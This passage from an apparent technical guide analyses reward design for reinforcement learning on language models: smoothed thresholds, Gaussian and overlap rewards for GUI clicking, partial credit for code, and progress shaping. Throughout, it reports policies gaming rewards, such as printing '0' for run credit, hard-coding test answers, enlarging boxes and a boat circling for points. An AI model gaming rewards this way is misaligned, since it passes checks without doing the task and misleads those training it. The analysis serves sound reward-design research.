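| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.0002 |
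| 9.2 | 0.285 | 0.286 | 0.0000001 |
| 50 | 0.007 | 0.397 | $2 \times 10^{-42}$ |

At $a = 5$, A earns more than B even though A never succeeds. As in the earlier coding example, checking individual outputs would not reveal this problem, because the curve scores every success above every failure.

The switch comes where $\sigma(-0.1a) = 0.4\,\sigma(0.1a)$, since B's bad failures earn practically nothing by then. The ratio of the two sigmoids is $e^{-0.1a}$, so the switch is at $a = \ln(2.5)/0.1$, or about 9.2. In general, if near misses and successes both lie a distance $m$ from the threshold and the other failures are far away, a policy that succeeds with probability $p$ beats one that always just misses only when

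$$a > \frac{\ln(1/p)}{m}$$

The curve has to be steeper when successes are rarer. With $m = 0.1$, $a$ must be above 30 for a success rate of 5% and above 46 for a rate of 1%. This is awkward because rewards are usually smoothed when successes are rare.

No finite $a$ prevents every near miss from scoring too well, either. At $a = 50$, a policy that always lands at $h = -0.008$ earns 0.401, slightly more than B's 0.397. A failing output can earn almost 0.5, so a policy that always misses narrowly enough can beat any policy that passes less than half the time. Moving the curve's centre into the passing region helps. With the centre at $h = 0.1$ and $a = 50$, a miss right at the threshold earns only 0.007. B's successes then earn 0.5 each instead of nearly 1, but B is still far ahead.

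The last column of the table shows that a steep curve can be nearly flat away from the threshold. The slope of the curve is $a\,\sigma(ah)(1-\sigma(ah))$, which at $h = -2$ is almost zero when $a = 50$. A policy whose outputs all lie there would learn as little as it does from the step. The steepness that gives the largest slope at a distance $d$ from the threshold is about $1.5/d$, or 0.8 for $d = 2$. In this example, the curve that best helps a policy climb from $h = -2$ has less than a tenth of the steepness needed to score B above A, so no single $a$ works well for both purposes.

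A policy-gradient method depends on the score differences that this slope creates, although it never computes the slope itself. At $a = 5$, attempts at $h = -2$ and $h = -1.9$ differ in score by about 0.00003, which group-relative training can enlarge to a full-sized advantage. At $a = 50$, they differ by about $5 \times 10^{-42}$, which is so much smaller than the small constant in the advantage formula that the resulting advantage is close to zero.

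### Gaussian rewards for clicking on a screen

The largest reported gain from a slope of this kind comes from *GUI grounding*, the task of turning an instruction such as "open the settings" into a position on a screenshot. The usual exact reward is 1 if the click falls inside the target's box. In *GUI-G²*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2025) replaced this reward with bell-shaped Gaussian curves. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads images, on about 100,000 examples, with eight attempts per instruction and a KL penalty of 0.04.

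The model predicts a box, and its centre counts as the click. If the centre is off by $d_x$ horizontally and $d_y$ vertically, the *point reward* is

$$R_{\text{point}} = \exp\!\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\frac{d_x^2}{\sigma_x^2} + \frac{d_y^2}{\sigma_y^2}\right]\right), \qquad \sigma_x = \alpha \cdot \text{width}, \quad \sigma_y = \alpha \cdot \text{height}$$

with $\alpha = 0.5$. A *coverage reward* is added, which measures how well a Gaussian drawn from the predicted box overlaps one drawn from the target. Both have a maximum of 1, and both reach it when the predicted box matches the target exactly.

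| Reward used in training | Accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|
| Hit or miss | 87.4% |
| 1 if the boxes overlap by more than 0.5 | 85.8% |
| Gaussian, same width for every target | 87.8% |
| Gaussian, inside the target only | 88.4% |
| Coverage reward only | 90.2% |
| Point reward only | 92.1% |
| Both Gaussian rewards | 93.3% |

ScreenSpot-v2, a standard benchmark, scores clicks by the hit-or-miss rule, so the 5.9-point gain is in the exact reward. Giving the slope the same width for every target removed nearly all of that gain, because one width is too loose for an icon and too tight for a panel.

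The Gaussian departs further from the exact reward than a sigmoid in the margin would, because it scores some misses above some hits. A click just outside the middle of an edge earns a point reward of 0.61, while a click just inside a corner earns 0.37. The miss still scores higher after the coverage reward is added, with a total of 1.49 against 1.15 for the hit when the predicted boxes are the right size.

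The formula also rewards hedging. Suppose two buttons of equal height, each 20 pixels wide, are 2 pixels apart, and the policy can't tell which one the instruction refers to. A box of the right size centred in the gap earns 1.41 whichever button is correct. Centring it on one of the buttons at random earns only 1.32 on average, even though that click hits the correct button half the time and a click in the gap always misses. Tang and colleagues don't report such behaviour, and it can't have been common enough to outweigh the gain in accuracy. But if it were confined to crowded toolbars, it wouldn't show up in a benchmark average.

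The claim that the reward guides the policy from any distance also needs qualifying. On ten hard examples that the model at first got wrong, its average distance from the target fell steadily from 290 to 150 pixels, while under hit-or-miss rewards it fluctuated between 200 and 400. But for a 20-pixel icon, the point reward at 290 pixels is about $10^{-183}$, which is effectively zero. A policy that starts that far from small targets has to improve through what it learns on larger ones.

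### How much of the gain comes from the slope

The comparison with the hit-or-miss reward has a weak baseline. Tang and colleagues list the untrained model at 88.8%, so their hit-or-miss run scored lower after training than before it. That suggests something in their setup suited this reward badly. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of about 93% for GTA1-7B, a model of the same size trained with a hit-or-miss reward. This is level with the Gaussian result, although GTA1-7B's training differed in other ways. The *MAI-UI Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models that operate phone and computer interfaces. Their developers also tried denser rewards, but these performed about the same as the hit-or-miss reward, so they kept the latter.

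Some of the smaller gains may be due to chance. When Yuan and colleagues repeated the same training with three random seeds, accuracy on ScreenSpot-v2 varied by up to 2.6 points. None of the 29 recent papers they surveyed reported this kind of variation, and the median gap between a new model and the best earlier one of its size was 1.15 points. Tang and colleagues' gain of 5.9 points is well above the 2.6-point variation, but the 1.2 points from adding the coverage reward are within it. Tang and colleagues' own results may contain similar noise. Their variant with a standard deviation of half the target's width scored 91.4%, while $\alpha = 0.5$ scored 93.3%, although the two formulas are the same as printed.

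Tang and colleagues also report a lead of 3.0 points over SE-GUI, which uses a reward based on distance from the centre. In *GUI-AC*, Lin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods under a common protocol, training on mobile, desktop and web tasks in turn. The Gaussian reward scored 80.3% against 78.9% for SE-GUI, less than half the original lead. These results support trying a slope when the hit-or-miss reward has stalled, but they don't show that a Gaussian reward beats a well-tuned hit-or-miss one.

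The exact reward in this task is itself sometimes wrong. Yuan and colleagues had people review clicks that the box rule rejected, and 14.4% of those on web screenshots did what the instruction asked, for example by hitting a checkbox's label or a second link to the same page. A Gaussian around one box doesn't fix this, since the second link may be far away. In a small training study, rewarding such clicks made no consistent difference, so these errors mattered more for evaluation than for training.

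### Overlap rewards and drifting box sizes

Another common slope for this task is *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that the predicted and target boxes share divided by the total area they cover. It runs from 0 for separate boxes to 1 for identical ones. In *GUI-G1*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the hit-or-miss reward alone and on IoU alone, using 300 examples each from mobile, web and desktop screens.

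In the run with the hit reward, clicks became more accurate, but the predicted boxes shrank and their overlap with the targets fell later in training. In the run with the IoU reward, the overlap improved, but the boxes grew and clicks became less accurate. Zhou and colleagues call both results reward hacking. If the goal is to click the right thing, only the second is reward hacking, because the hit reward depends only on the box's centre and doesn't constrain its size.

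Overlap can rise while clicks get worse. In one example, the target is 20 pixels wide and the predicted box has the same height. If the box is 41 pixels wide and starts at the target's left edge, the IoU is 0.49, but its centre lies half a pixel outside the target, so the click misses. If the box has the right width but sits 9 pixels too far to one side, the click hits, but the IoU is only 0.38. A policy that is unsure of the position can gain overlap by drawing a larger box.

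Zhou and colleagues addressed this by adding a third term, which increases as each edge of the predicted box gets closer to the matching edge of the target. Their final reward was the hit reward plus 0.25 times IoU plus 0.125 times the box term, and adding it improved both accuracy and overlap. The box term failed completely when used alone, and the model stopped producing answers in the right format. Zhou and colleagues suspect it failed because even badly placed boxes earned some reward. The formula supports that explanation, since a box that is off by a tenth of the screen's width still scores about 0.95.

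*GUI-C²* (2026) avoids some of the conflict by having the model predict a click point and a box separately, so a larger box no longer moves the click. The hit rule scores the point, and IoU scores the box, which the system uses to decide where to look more closely.

### When a continuous measure is already the goal

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends a continuous reward over a pass/fail one, preferably one that measures the goal itself. Its ideal example is IoU, which it describes as unhackable. The book accepts pass/fail rewards when the task itself is pass/fail and the model already succeeds sometimes.

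This advice depends mainly on the condition that the measure equal the goal. Zhou and colleagues' result shows that IoU does not meet this condition for clicking. IoU comes much closer for locating objects in photographs, where the box itself is the answer. *Iterative Visual Thinking and the Self-Correction Mirage in VLM Grounding* (2026) trained a model for that task on IoU plus a small term for valid formatting. An earlier version of the reward, with six components and 15 adjustable parameters, had made training unstable.

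Even there, the benchmark partly counts how many boxes exceed an IoU of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, and those thresholds bring back the near-miss problem. A policy that always reaches 0.49 has a higher average IoU than one that is perfect 40% of the time and gets 0 otherwise, but at the 0.5 threshold the first scores 0% and the second 40%. IoU is a safe reward only if the designer would choose the first policy.

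Before smoothing a threshold, it helps to know where it came from. If someone added it to make results easy to report, the continuous measure underneath may be the true goal, in which case the designer can train on it directly. If the threshold marks the point where the output starts to work, a continuous measure is a proxy. In Verma's example of a proxy that failed, a search agent earned a reward for the words its answer shared with a reference answer. The agent could learn from the differences in reward between attempts, but it began to make needless search calls, and training collapsed. The book also recommends running a reward on hand-made good, bad and near-miss outputs before training. For a smoothed threshold, that check should include mixtures, such as policies A and B above.

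### Putting the slope on one side only

If near misses are the danger, a designer can pay for quality only among outputs that pass. Lian, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-AGILE*, did this for clicking:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + \exp(-C\,d^2) & \text{inside the target's box} \\ 0 & \text{outside it} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ runs from 0 at the centre to 1 at the box's edge, and $C$ sets how quickly the bonus fades. The reward still jumps at the edge, so a miss earns nothing and policy A's strategy is worthless.

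The reward can still favour a policy that succeeds less often but lands closer to the centre. With $C = 4$, a policy that always hits the very edge earns 1.02 on average, while one that hits the exact centre 60% of the time and misses otherwise earns 1.2. But unlike the $2\varepsilon$ guarantee, this reward puts a meaningful limit on the loss. Every success earns between 1 and 2, so the policy that maximises the reward must succeed at least half as often as the policy with the highest success rate. Capping the bonus at 0.1 instead of 1 raises that minimum from half to 91%.

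A passing-side slope can't help a policy that always misses. Lian and colleagues trained on two examples per step, and in the first pass through their data, only 61.8% of steps had a hit for both examples in the first round of sampling. When every attempt at an example missed, they cropped the screenshot to a smaller area that still contained the target and sampled again, up to four times in all. They varied the target's position in the crop so that the model couldn't learn to click the middle. In their ablation on ScreenSpot-Pro, a harder benchmark of professional software on high-resolution screens, the sloped reward improved performance by 10% and the cropping by 12.4%. Both gains were slight on ScreenSpot-v2.

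Tang and colleagues' inside-only result, 88.4% against 93.3%, also suggests that most of the benefit for learning comes from the slope outside the target, the same region where the policy gets reward for near misses.

A compromise is to slope the failing side and keep a gap at the threshold. In a comparison run in *Where Not to Learn* (2026), a click inside the box earned 1, and a validly formatted click outside it earned from about 0.4 down to −0.2 as the distance grew. The gap looks generous, but its protection depends on all three levels. A policy that succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise fails badly beats one that always just misses when

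$$p > \frac{r_{\text{near}} - r_{\text{far}}}{r_{\text{pass}} - r_{\text{far}}}$$

With these numbers, the right-hand side is $0.6/1.2$, or 50%, so policy B would still lose to policy A. The negative score for distant misses offsets much of the gap's effect. To protect a policy that succeeds 10% of the time, the score for a near miss can be at most a tenth of the way from the worst failure's score to the score for a pass.

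### Sharpening the slope during training

No fixed steepness both gives a useful signal for distant failures and penalises near misses enough, so an obvious plan is to start with a gentle slope and steepen it during training. In the worked example, $a$ would start near 0.8 and end well above 9.2.

There is little direct evidence for such schedules. Tang and colleagues used one value of $\alpha$ throughout their main run, and Lian and colleagues picked $C$ by grid search. Levy and Ermon's algorithm gradually reduces the policy's randomness but doesn't change the reward's steepness, and in their experiments they kept the randomness fixed too. The nearest test is Sun and colleagues' switch from a test-count reward to a pass/fail one, which had mixed results.

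Verma gives a timing rule for a related setting, where an agent's bonus rewards depend on its success at the main task. That dependence should be graded while the agent almost never succeeds, and strict once it succeeds some of the time. For the sigmoid, this means steepening the curve in response to the measured success rate rather than on a fixed timetable. The condition $a > \ln(1/p)/m$ gives a target. If the policy passes 5% of the time and its near misses and successes lie about 0.1 from the threshold, $a$ should already be above 30.

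If the curve stays gentle for too long, steepening it later may not undo the damage. During the gentle phase, the policy can settle into A's behaviour and practically stop producing B's. This is harmless if A's outputs can improve gradually, as with a click that lands a few pixels off, because at $a = 50$ the curve still has a slope of 0.33 at $h = -0.1$, which can push them over the threshold. But some near misses can't be improved into successes, such as a program whose design can pass nine tests but never the tenth. The policy then has to rediscover B's approach after almost never producing it.

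Group-relative training can turn tiny score differences into full-sized advantages. This happens, for example, in a group where every attempt just misses and outputs at $h = -0.10$ and $h = -0.11$ score 0.0067 and 0.0041 at $a = 50$. A steeper curve corrects the ranking only in groups that contain a success, and all-fail groups still train the policy to miss by less. The schedule should therefore end with the exact reward, under which an all-fail group has no effect on the policy.

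## Giving partial credit for incomplete work

A program that fails its tests has no equivalent of the distance between a missed click and its button, but the verifier can still record whether the program parsed, ran and printed something, and how many tests it passed. Partial credit turns one of these records into a graded reward. This section covers credit for finished outputs, mostly programs, and leaves rewards for single steps within an attempt for later.

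### A small reward for running without errors

In *Agnostics*, Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write code in languages with little training data, such as Lua and Fortran. Their standard reward was pass/fail, and they used group-relative training with 32 attempts per problem and no KL penalty. In a side experiment, they trained Qwen3 4B to solve competitive programming problems from Codeforces in Lua. A program that passed every test still earned 1, but one that finished without an error and printed a wrong answer now earned 0.2.

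| Reward used in training | Held-out Codeforces problems solved | LiveCodeBench problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 24.76% | 23.00% |
| With 0.2 for running, first run | 13.33% | 18.57% |
| With 0.2 for running, second run | 15.62% | 20.16% |

Both columns count only programs that passed every test. During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions. The policy often labeled its answer a "draft" and then wrote a program unrelated to the problem, such as one that only printed "0".

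The Codeforces result is the stronger of the two. Chance could explain much of the drop on LiveCodeBench, another set of programming problems, because two more pass/fail runs with the same settings scored 19.87% and 21.58%. With partial credit, the policy still learned to program in Lua and ended well above the untrained model, which solved 11% of LiveCodeBench, but it learned less well than it would have under the exact reward.

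Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried giving credit to programs that passed only the public tests, the examples printed in the problem statement. The policy learned to hard-code the expected outputs. Rewarding programs for running without errors also led the policy to write empty ones.

### When a sure hack beats an honest attempt

Suppose a hack, such as printing "0", always earns the partial credit $c$. An honest attempt solves the problem with probability $p$ and earns 1. When it fails, it still earns $c$ with probability $q$, because some failed programs run cleanly and others crash. The hack has the higher expected reward when

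$$c > p + (1-p)\,q\,c \qquad\text{or, solved for } p,\qquad p < \frac{c\,(1-q)}{1-qc}$$

With $c = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the hack earns more reward on average than an honest attempt whenever the success rate is below about 11%. This break-even rate rises to 20% if honest failures never earn the credit, and falls to 2.4% if 90% of them earn it. If all of them earn it, the hack never does better than an honest attempt. The hack's only advantage is that it earns the credit more reliably than an honest failure does. A policy that seldom crashes therefore gains little by exploiting the credit for running, but it also learns little from that credit.

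The comparison applies to each prompt separately. A policy with an average success rate of 25% may solve some problems nearly every time and others only 2% of the time, and it gets more reward by printing "0" on the second kind. Switching to the hack on those problems loses few solutions at first. It loses more later, because the policy stops making the attempts from which it could have learned to solve them.

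A designer who knows $p$ and $q$ can also calculate the largest safe credit, $p/(1-(1-p)q)$. At a 1% success rate with $q = 0.5$, it is about 0.02, a tenth of the credit Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues gave.

Under group-relative training, however, a smaller credit may not help. When every attempt in a group fails, dividing by the standard deviation enlarges even a tiny credit. At a 1% success rate, 72% of groups of 32 contain no success, and in those groups the size of the credit makes practically no difference. The break-even formula describes expected reward, before this division, so it understates the danger. It is more accurate for a trainer who skips the division.

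### Paying by stages

The schedule in Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, pays much more for much less. It has five levels:

| Furthest stage reached | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not parse | 0 |
| Parses | 0.2 |
| Runs without an error | 0.4 |
| Prints anything | 0.6 |
| Passes $k$ of $T$ tests | $0.6 + 0.4\,k/T$ |

Sijwali and Saha chose the levels after looking at how programs failed. About 60% of failures printed a wrong output and 25% printed nothing, often because the program computed a value but never printed it. Under a pass/fail reward, that mistake gets the same score as a syntax error.

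A one-line program that prints "0" earns at least 0.6. With $q = 0.5$, the break-even formula puts the threshold at 43%, so the hack beats any honest attempt that succeeds less often than that. This is somewhat too pessimistic, because failures that print nothing still earn something. If $f$ is the average credit for an honest failure, the hack pays when

$$p < \frac{c-f}{1-f}$$

The remaining 15% of failures in Sijwali and Saha's counts were timeouts, crashes and memory errors. If those programs all parsed, $f$ is $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.25 \times 0.4 + 0.15 \times 0.2$, or 0.49, before any credit for individual tests. The threshold is then about 22%. The three models in their benchmark solved 14.3%, 7.6% and 1.3% of the problems, so on average each would have done better by printing "0".

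The full reward weights this schedule at 0.6 and a security check at 0.4. A program that only prints "0" has no security flaws, so it earns 0.76 out of 1.

The experiment is too small to show whether the model learned this hack. Sijwali and Saha trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters and evaluated each version on 20 prompts. The best version wrote valid syntax for 60% of them, up from 45% before reinforcement learning, but passed at least one test on only one prompt. Two other versions fell to 15% and 25% valid syntax. They did not train a version with a pass/fail reward for comparison, and they call the study a pilot. The reported average rewards also don't fit the schedule. Clean security alone is worth 0.4, and 60% valid syntax should add at least 0.07, yet the best version's average is 0.41. The evaluation may have used the plain share of tests passed instead.

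### Counting the tests passed

Credit for passing tests is harder to earn without working on the problem if the policy can't see the tests. In *Bridging Online and Offline RL* (2026), for example, the policy revises its program over several turns and sees one failing public test after each turn. Its reward is the share of hidden tests the program passes, so hard-coding answers to the public tests gains it little.

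A program can still get reward by guessing. Suppose a problem has a yes-or-no answer and ten hidden tests in random order, five of which expect "YES". The table shows the average reward for a program that always prints "YES".

| Reward | Average for always printing "YES" |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail | 0 |
| 0.2 for running with a wrong answer | 0.20 |
| Sijwali and Saha's stages | 0.80 |
| Share of tests passed | 0.50 |
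| Share passed before the first failure | 0.08 |
| Square of the share passed before the first failure | 0.02 |

If honest failures earn nothing, each figure is also the break-even success rate. Honest failures often also pass some tests by luck, which lowers the rate. Stopping the count at the first failure accounts for most of the drop in the constant program's reward, because the program passes half the tests but on average less than one before its first mistake.

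In *RefineRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the reward in the last row. A program that passes $k^*$ of $T$ tests before its first failure earns $(k^*/T)^2$. With ten tests, passing the first adds 0.01 to the reward and passing the last adds 0.19. They compared this reward with a linear version, $k^*/T$, and with pass/fail by training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on competitive programming problems and on its own earlier attempts at them.

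| Reward used in training | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 62.65% | 55.21% |
| Pass/fail | 64.22% | 55.36% |
| Linear | 68.23% | 59.86% |
| Squared | 70.40% | 61.57% |

These scores are for a single attempt that must pass every test, so partial credit raised the exact reward. The ranking was the same when the model could revise its answer up to 16 times. In that setting, the model trained on pass/fail scored slightly lower than the untrained one on the v5 problems (70.55% against 71.29%).

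Moving from pass/fail to linear credit adds 4 to 4.5 points, and moving from linear to squared credit adds about 2. Fu and colleagues averaged each score over 16 evaluations, which removes the noise from sampling answers but not the noise between training runs. Three pass/fail runs in Lua by Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues differed by about 3 points, which is more than the gain from squaring but less than the gain from linear credit, so the case for squaring is weaker than the case for partial credit. Fu and colleagues say squaring discourages hacks aimed at the early tests, but their comparison measures accuracy, not how often such hacks occurred.

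Squaring doesn't remove the near-miss problem. A policy whose programs always pass the first nine of ten tests and fail the last earns 0.81, more than the 0.80 average of a policy that solves the problem 80% of the time and otherwise earns nothing. A higher power works like a steeper sigmoid. At the tenth power, the near miss earns only 0.35, but a program that passes half the tests earns 0.001, and the reward is almost flat for weak programs.

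Counting up to the first failure also makes the reward depend on the order of the tests. A program that fails only the first test gets no reward, while one that passes many trivial tests at the start gets a substantial reward. If the public examples come first, a program can again get reward by hard-coding their answers.

### Easy tests outnumber hard ones

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Binary* that test suites contain many more easy tests than hard ones. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the programs written by the untrained Qwen3-8B passed it. On 53% of the problems in TACO, a set of programming tasks, over 90% of the tests were easy. A plain count of passed tests therefore rewards a policy mainly for passing more easy tests, an effect they call *cardinality bias*.

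They explain it by saying that easy tests inflate the group average, but the effect is easier to see in the differences between programs. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every reward, so it cancels out when the trainer subtracts the average. Tests that most programs pass and some fail cause the problem, because a program can gain more by passing forty of those than by solving the five cases that need a better algorithm.

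Their method, VeRPO, gives each test its own weight. Let $\rho_j$ be the share of programs in the group that pass test $j$. The weight is

$$w_j = \frac{e^{-\alpha \rho_j}}{\hat N(\rho_j) + \delta}$$

The numerator is larger for tests that few programs pass, and Wang and colleagues set $\alpha = 2$. In the denominator, $\hat N(\rho_j)$ is a smoothed count of the tests with a similar pass rate, so a hundred easy tests together count roughly as much as one. The constant $\delta$ only prevents division by very small numbers.

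One worked example has 100 easy tests with a 95% pass rate and 10 hard tests with a 20% pass rate. Program A passes 90 easy tests and no hard ones, while Program B passes 50 easy tests and 5 hard ones.

| Scoring rule | Program A | Program B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tests passed | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Weights for difficulty only | 13.5 | 10.85 |
| Weights for difficulty and number of similar tests | 0.135 | 0.41 |

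B comes out ahead only with the full weights. Weighting for difficulty alone isn't enough, because there are ten times as many easy tests as hard ones, and each hard test counts only 4.5 times as much as an easy one.

VeRPO adds these weighted scores to an ordinary pass/fail reward, which shrinks slightly with each extra attempt. Wang and colleagues tested the parts separately on Codeforces problems, allowing up to four attempts with feedback in between:

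| Credit for individual tests | On its own | Added to the pass/fail part |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.68% |
| Share of tests passed | 29.41% | 35.75% |
| Weights for difficulty only | 35.23% | 35.11% |
| Full weights | 37.62% | 40.44% |

Standard group-relative training with a pass/fail reward scored 31.61%, and VeRPO scored 40.44%, a headline gain of 8.83 points. About 3 points of that gain remain when VeRPO gives no credit for individual tests, so partial credit accounts for the other 5.8. Wang and colleagues write that both simpler schemes, when used alone, do worse than pass/fail, but the difficulty weights did better on Codeforces. The gains were much smaller when the policy had only one attempt, averaging 1.26 points over six benchmarks.

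Rewarding the plain share of tests passed reduced the number of flat groups but scored 2 points below pass/fail. That gap could be noise, but even if it is, having fewer flat groups doesn't guarantee better programs. Fu and colleagues' linear reward did beat pass/fail, possibly because it stops counting at the first failure, so passing easy tests after failing a hard one adds nothing. The two experiments also used different models, data and numbers of tests, and neither isolates the cause.

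Replacing VeRPO's fixed scaling with division by the group's standard deviation lowered the Codeforces score from 40.44% to 38.05%. This drop is modest, but it is consistent with the argument above that this division enlarges small credits.

A policy can also exploit heavy weights on rarely passed tests. Another of Wang and colleagues' examples has 100 easy tests with a combined weight of 0.15 and one hard test with a weight of 0.67. Suppose the hard test has no solution, so the correct output is "-1". A program that always prints "-1" passes only that test and earns 0.67, over four times as much as a program that passes all the easy ones. A full solution earns about 1.77 with the pass/fail part included, and a real attempt that fails the hard test but passes most easy ones earns about 0.14. The constant program therefore earns more on average than real attempts if fewer than 32% of them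 succeed. This advantage shrinks as more programs pass the hard test, because its weight falls. But a designer who uses such weights should check which programs pass the rare tests.

### Progress markers that a second model inserts

Some programs have no tests to count. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to enter data science competitions on Kaggle. The policy writes a program that loads data, trains a predictor and saves its predictions, which the environment then scores. A program that crashes while loading the data fails to produce a valid entry, and so does one that saves its predictions in the wrong place.

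To track how far each program gets, a frozen copy of the starting model edits it before it runs, inserting print statements such as "loaded data" and "trained model" after the corresponding operations. A script then searches the output for seven such messages. A program that fails completely earns −10, each message found adds 0.1, and a valid entry earns its actual score, usually between −1 and 1.

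The gap between these levels is the design's best protection. A failed program with all seven markers receives −9.3, while even a valid entry with a score of 0 receives 9.3 points more. If honest failures earn no markers, collecting all seven without trying to produce a valid entry gives a higher average reward only when fewer than 7% of honest attempts succeed. Some risk remains at the start of training, because Yang and colleagues chose tasks on which the untrained model produced at least one valid entry in 128 samples, so its success rate could be as low as 0.8%.

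Yang and colleagues used a separate model to insert the markers because a policy that wrote its own could print them without doing the work. With this separation, the policy isn't asked to print markers, but it still can, because they are fixed strings and the described script accepts them wherever they come from. The policy can also learn what they look like, since half of its prompts ask it to improve an earlier solution, and they say that it sees the terminal output in those cases. Putting a random code in each marker and changing it on every run would stop the policy from copying markers it had seen. It wouldn't help when a program really does train a model but the model is useless.

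In Yang and colleagues' plots for three tasks, average scores rose faster and levelled off sooner with the markers than without them. Without the markers, more runs failed to produce any valid entry. The plotted scores exclude the partial credit, so the policy collecting markers just for that credit can't explain the improvement.

The exact reward also led to a failure in these experiments. On a task that asked for the phrase carrying a tweet's sentiment, the policy skipped machine learning and searched the test text with a hand-coded copy of the scoring formula. Yang and colleagues attribute this to limited feedback, because a program that ignores the training data can be the easiest one to improve when loading the data correctly is difficult and earns no reward.

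### Refusing partial credit

DeepCoder, an open model with 14 billion parameters, was trained with a reward of 1 for passing every sampled test and 0 otherwise. Luo, Tan and colleagues report in *Agentica x Together AI* that training on 24,000 programming problems raised its LiveCodeBench score from 53.0% to 60.6%. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepCoder-14B*, the developers avoided partial rewards because these could lead to reward hacking. For problems with many tests, they used only the 15 hardest, as The Decoder's *deepcoder 14b matches openais o3 mini performance with a smaller footprint* reports. Skipping the other tests saves computing time and rarely changes the reward, since a program that passes the hardest tests usually passes the easier ones too.

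DeepCoder started from a model that already solved about half of the benchmark, so many of its groups probably contained both passes and failures. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues tested the same approach in a harder setting, Fortran. On their training problems, Qwen3 4B passed every test in 0.09% of attempts, or 158 programs out of roughly 172,000. At that average rate, at least 97% of groups of 32 are flat. The reward was zero for the first several training steps, but the model then began to learn, and its score on the Fortran version of LiveCodeBench rose from near zero to about 15%.

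During training, the prompt included a paragraph of advice on common Fortran mistakes, which was left out for the final evaluation. Many of the model's early errors, such as wrong syntax, were ones that a single lucky success can help correct across problems, which may be why so few successes were enough. Learning could be much slower to start on a task where each problem needs a separate insight.

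### What makes credit hard to farm

The clearest difference between the credits that helped and the ones that policies exploited is whether a program can earn them without using the problem statement. A program can parse, run and print without using it. Passing hidden tests usually requires it, with exceptions such as yes-or-no problems. A designer can check a credit before training by scoring a few worthless programs: an empty one, some that print a constant, and one that hard-codes the public examples. The highest of their scores is $c$ in the formula, and a sample from the starting policy gives $p$ and $f$ for each prompt.

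If a worthless program scores $s_0$ on a prompt, one possible repair is to pay only for what exceeds it. The reward for a score $s$ becomes

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}\right)$$

With this rescaling, always printing "YES" on the yes-or-no problem earns 0 instead of 0.5, and passing nine of ten tests earns 0.8 instead of 0.9. None of the experiments above tried the rescaling, and it protects only against the hacks that the designer thought to score.

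Training can stall even when partial credit is hard to exploit, as it did on Sun and colleagues' pattern puzzles when the reward was the share of tests passed. To be useful, partial credit has to go to failed attempts that training can turn into successes, such as a program with the right algorithm and a mistake in one edge case.

The trainer should log the partial credit and the full-pass rate separately. In the Lua experiment, the combined reward would have looked good while the policy was learning to print "0". If partial credit rises for many steps and the full-pass rate doesn't, the trainer should read the programs that earn the partial credit, then remove that credit or switch to the exact reward.

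## Rewarding progress along the way

Partial credit scores a finished output. When a task takes many steps, a designer can also reward progress along the way, which spreads the signal from one final reward over the steps that led to it. But a policy can often collect extra reward by making the same progress again and again. Potential-based shaping, a method from 1999, prevents this by subtracting reward for every step back, but it helps language models less than one would expect from its guarantee.

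### A bicycle and a boat that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They first rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal without penalizing it for driving away. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their report that the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. On each circle, it gained reward while heading towards the goal and lost none on the way back.

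A better-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, players score points by hitting targets along the course, not by advancing around it. OpenAI assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. Instead, the trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more on average than human players. The reward for hitting targets was part of the game rather than a bonus OpenAI had added, but it failed in the same way as the bicycle's reward.

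Suppose a walker starts 10 steps from a goal worth 10 points, has 100 steps in all, and earns a bonus of 1 point for each step closer. It earns 20 points by walking straight to the goal, but 50 by stepping away and back 50 times without ever reaching it.

### Paying for changes in potential

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced such failures to the form of the bonus and gave a form that avoids them. The designer chooses a *potential function* $\Phi$, which gives every state $s$ a score for how promising it is. A step from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns, on top of the exact reward,

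$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 by which the trainer multiplies rewards for each step of delay. With no discount, $\gamma = 1$ and the bonus is the change in potential. If the walker's potential is minus the distance to the goal, a step closer earns 1 and a step away loses 1, so fifty loops earn a total bonus of 0.

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted bonuses are

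$$\big[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big] + \big[\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big] + \big[\gamma^3\Phi(s_3) - \gamma^2\Phi(s_2)\big]$$

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For an episode of $N$ steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^N\,\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

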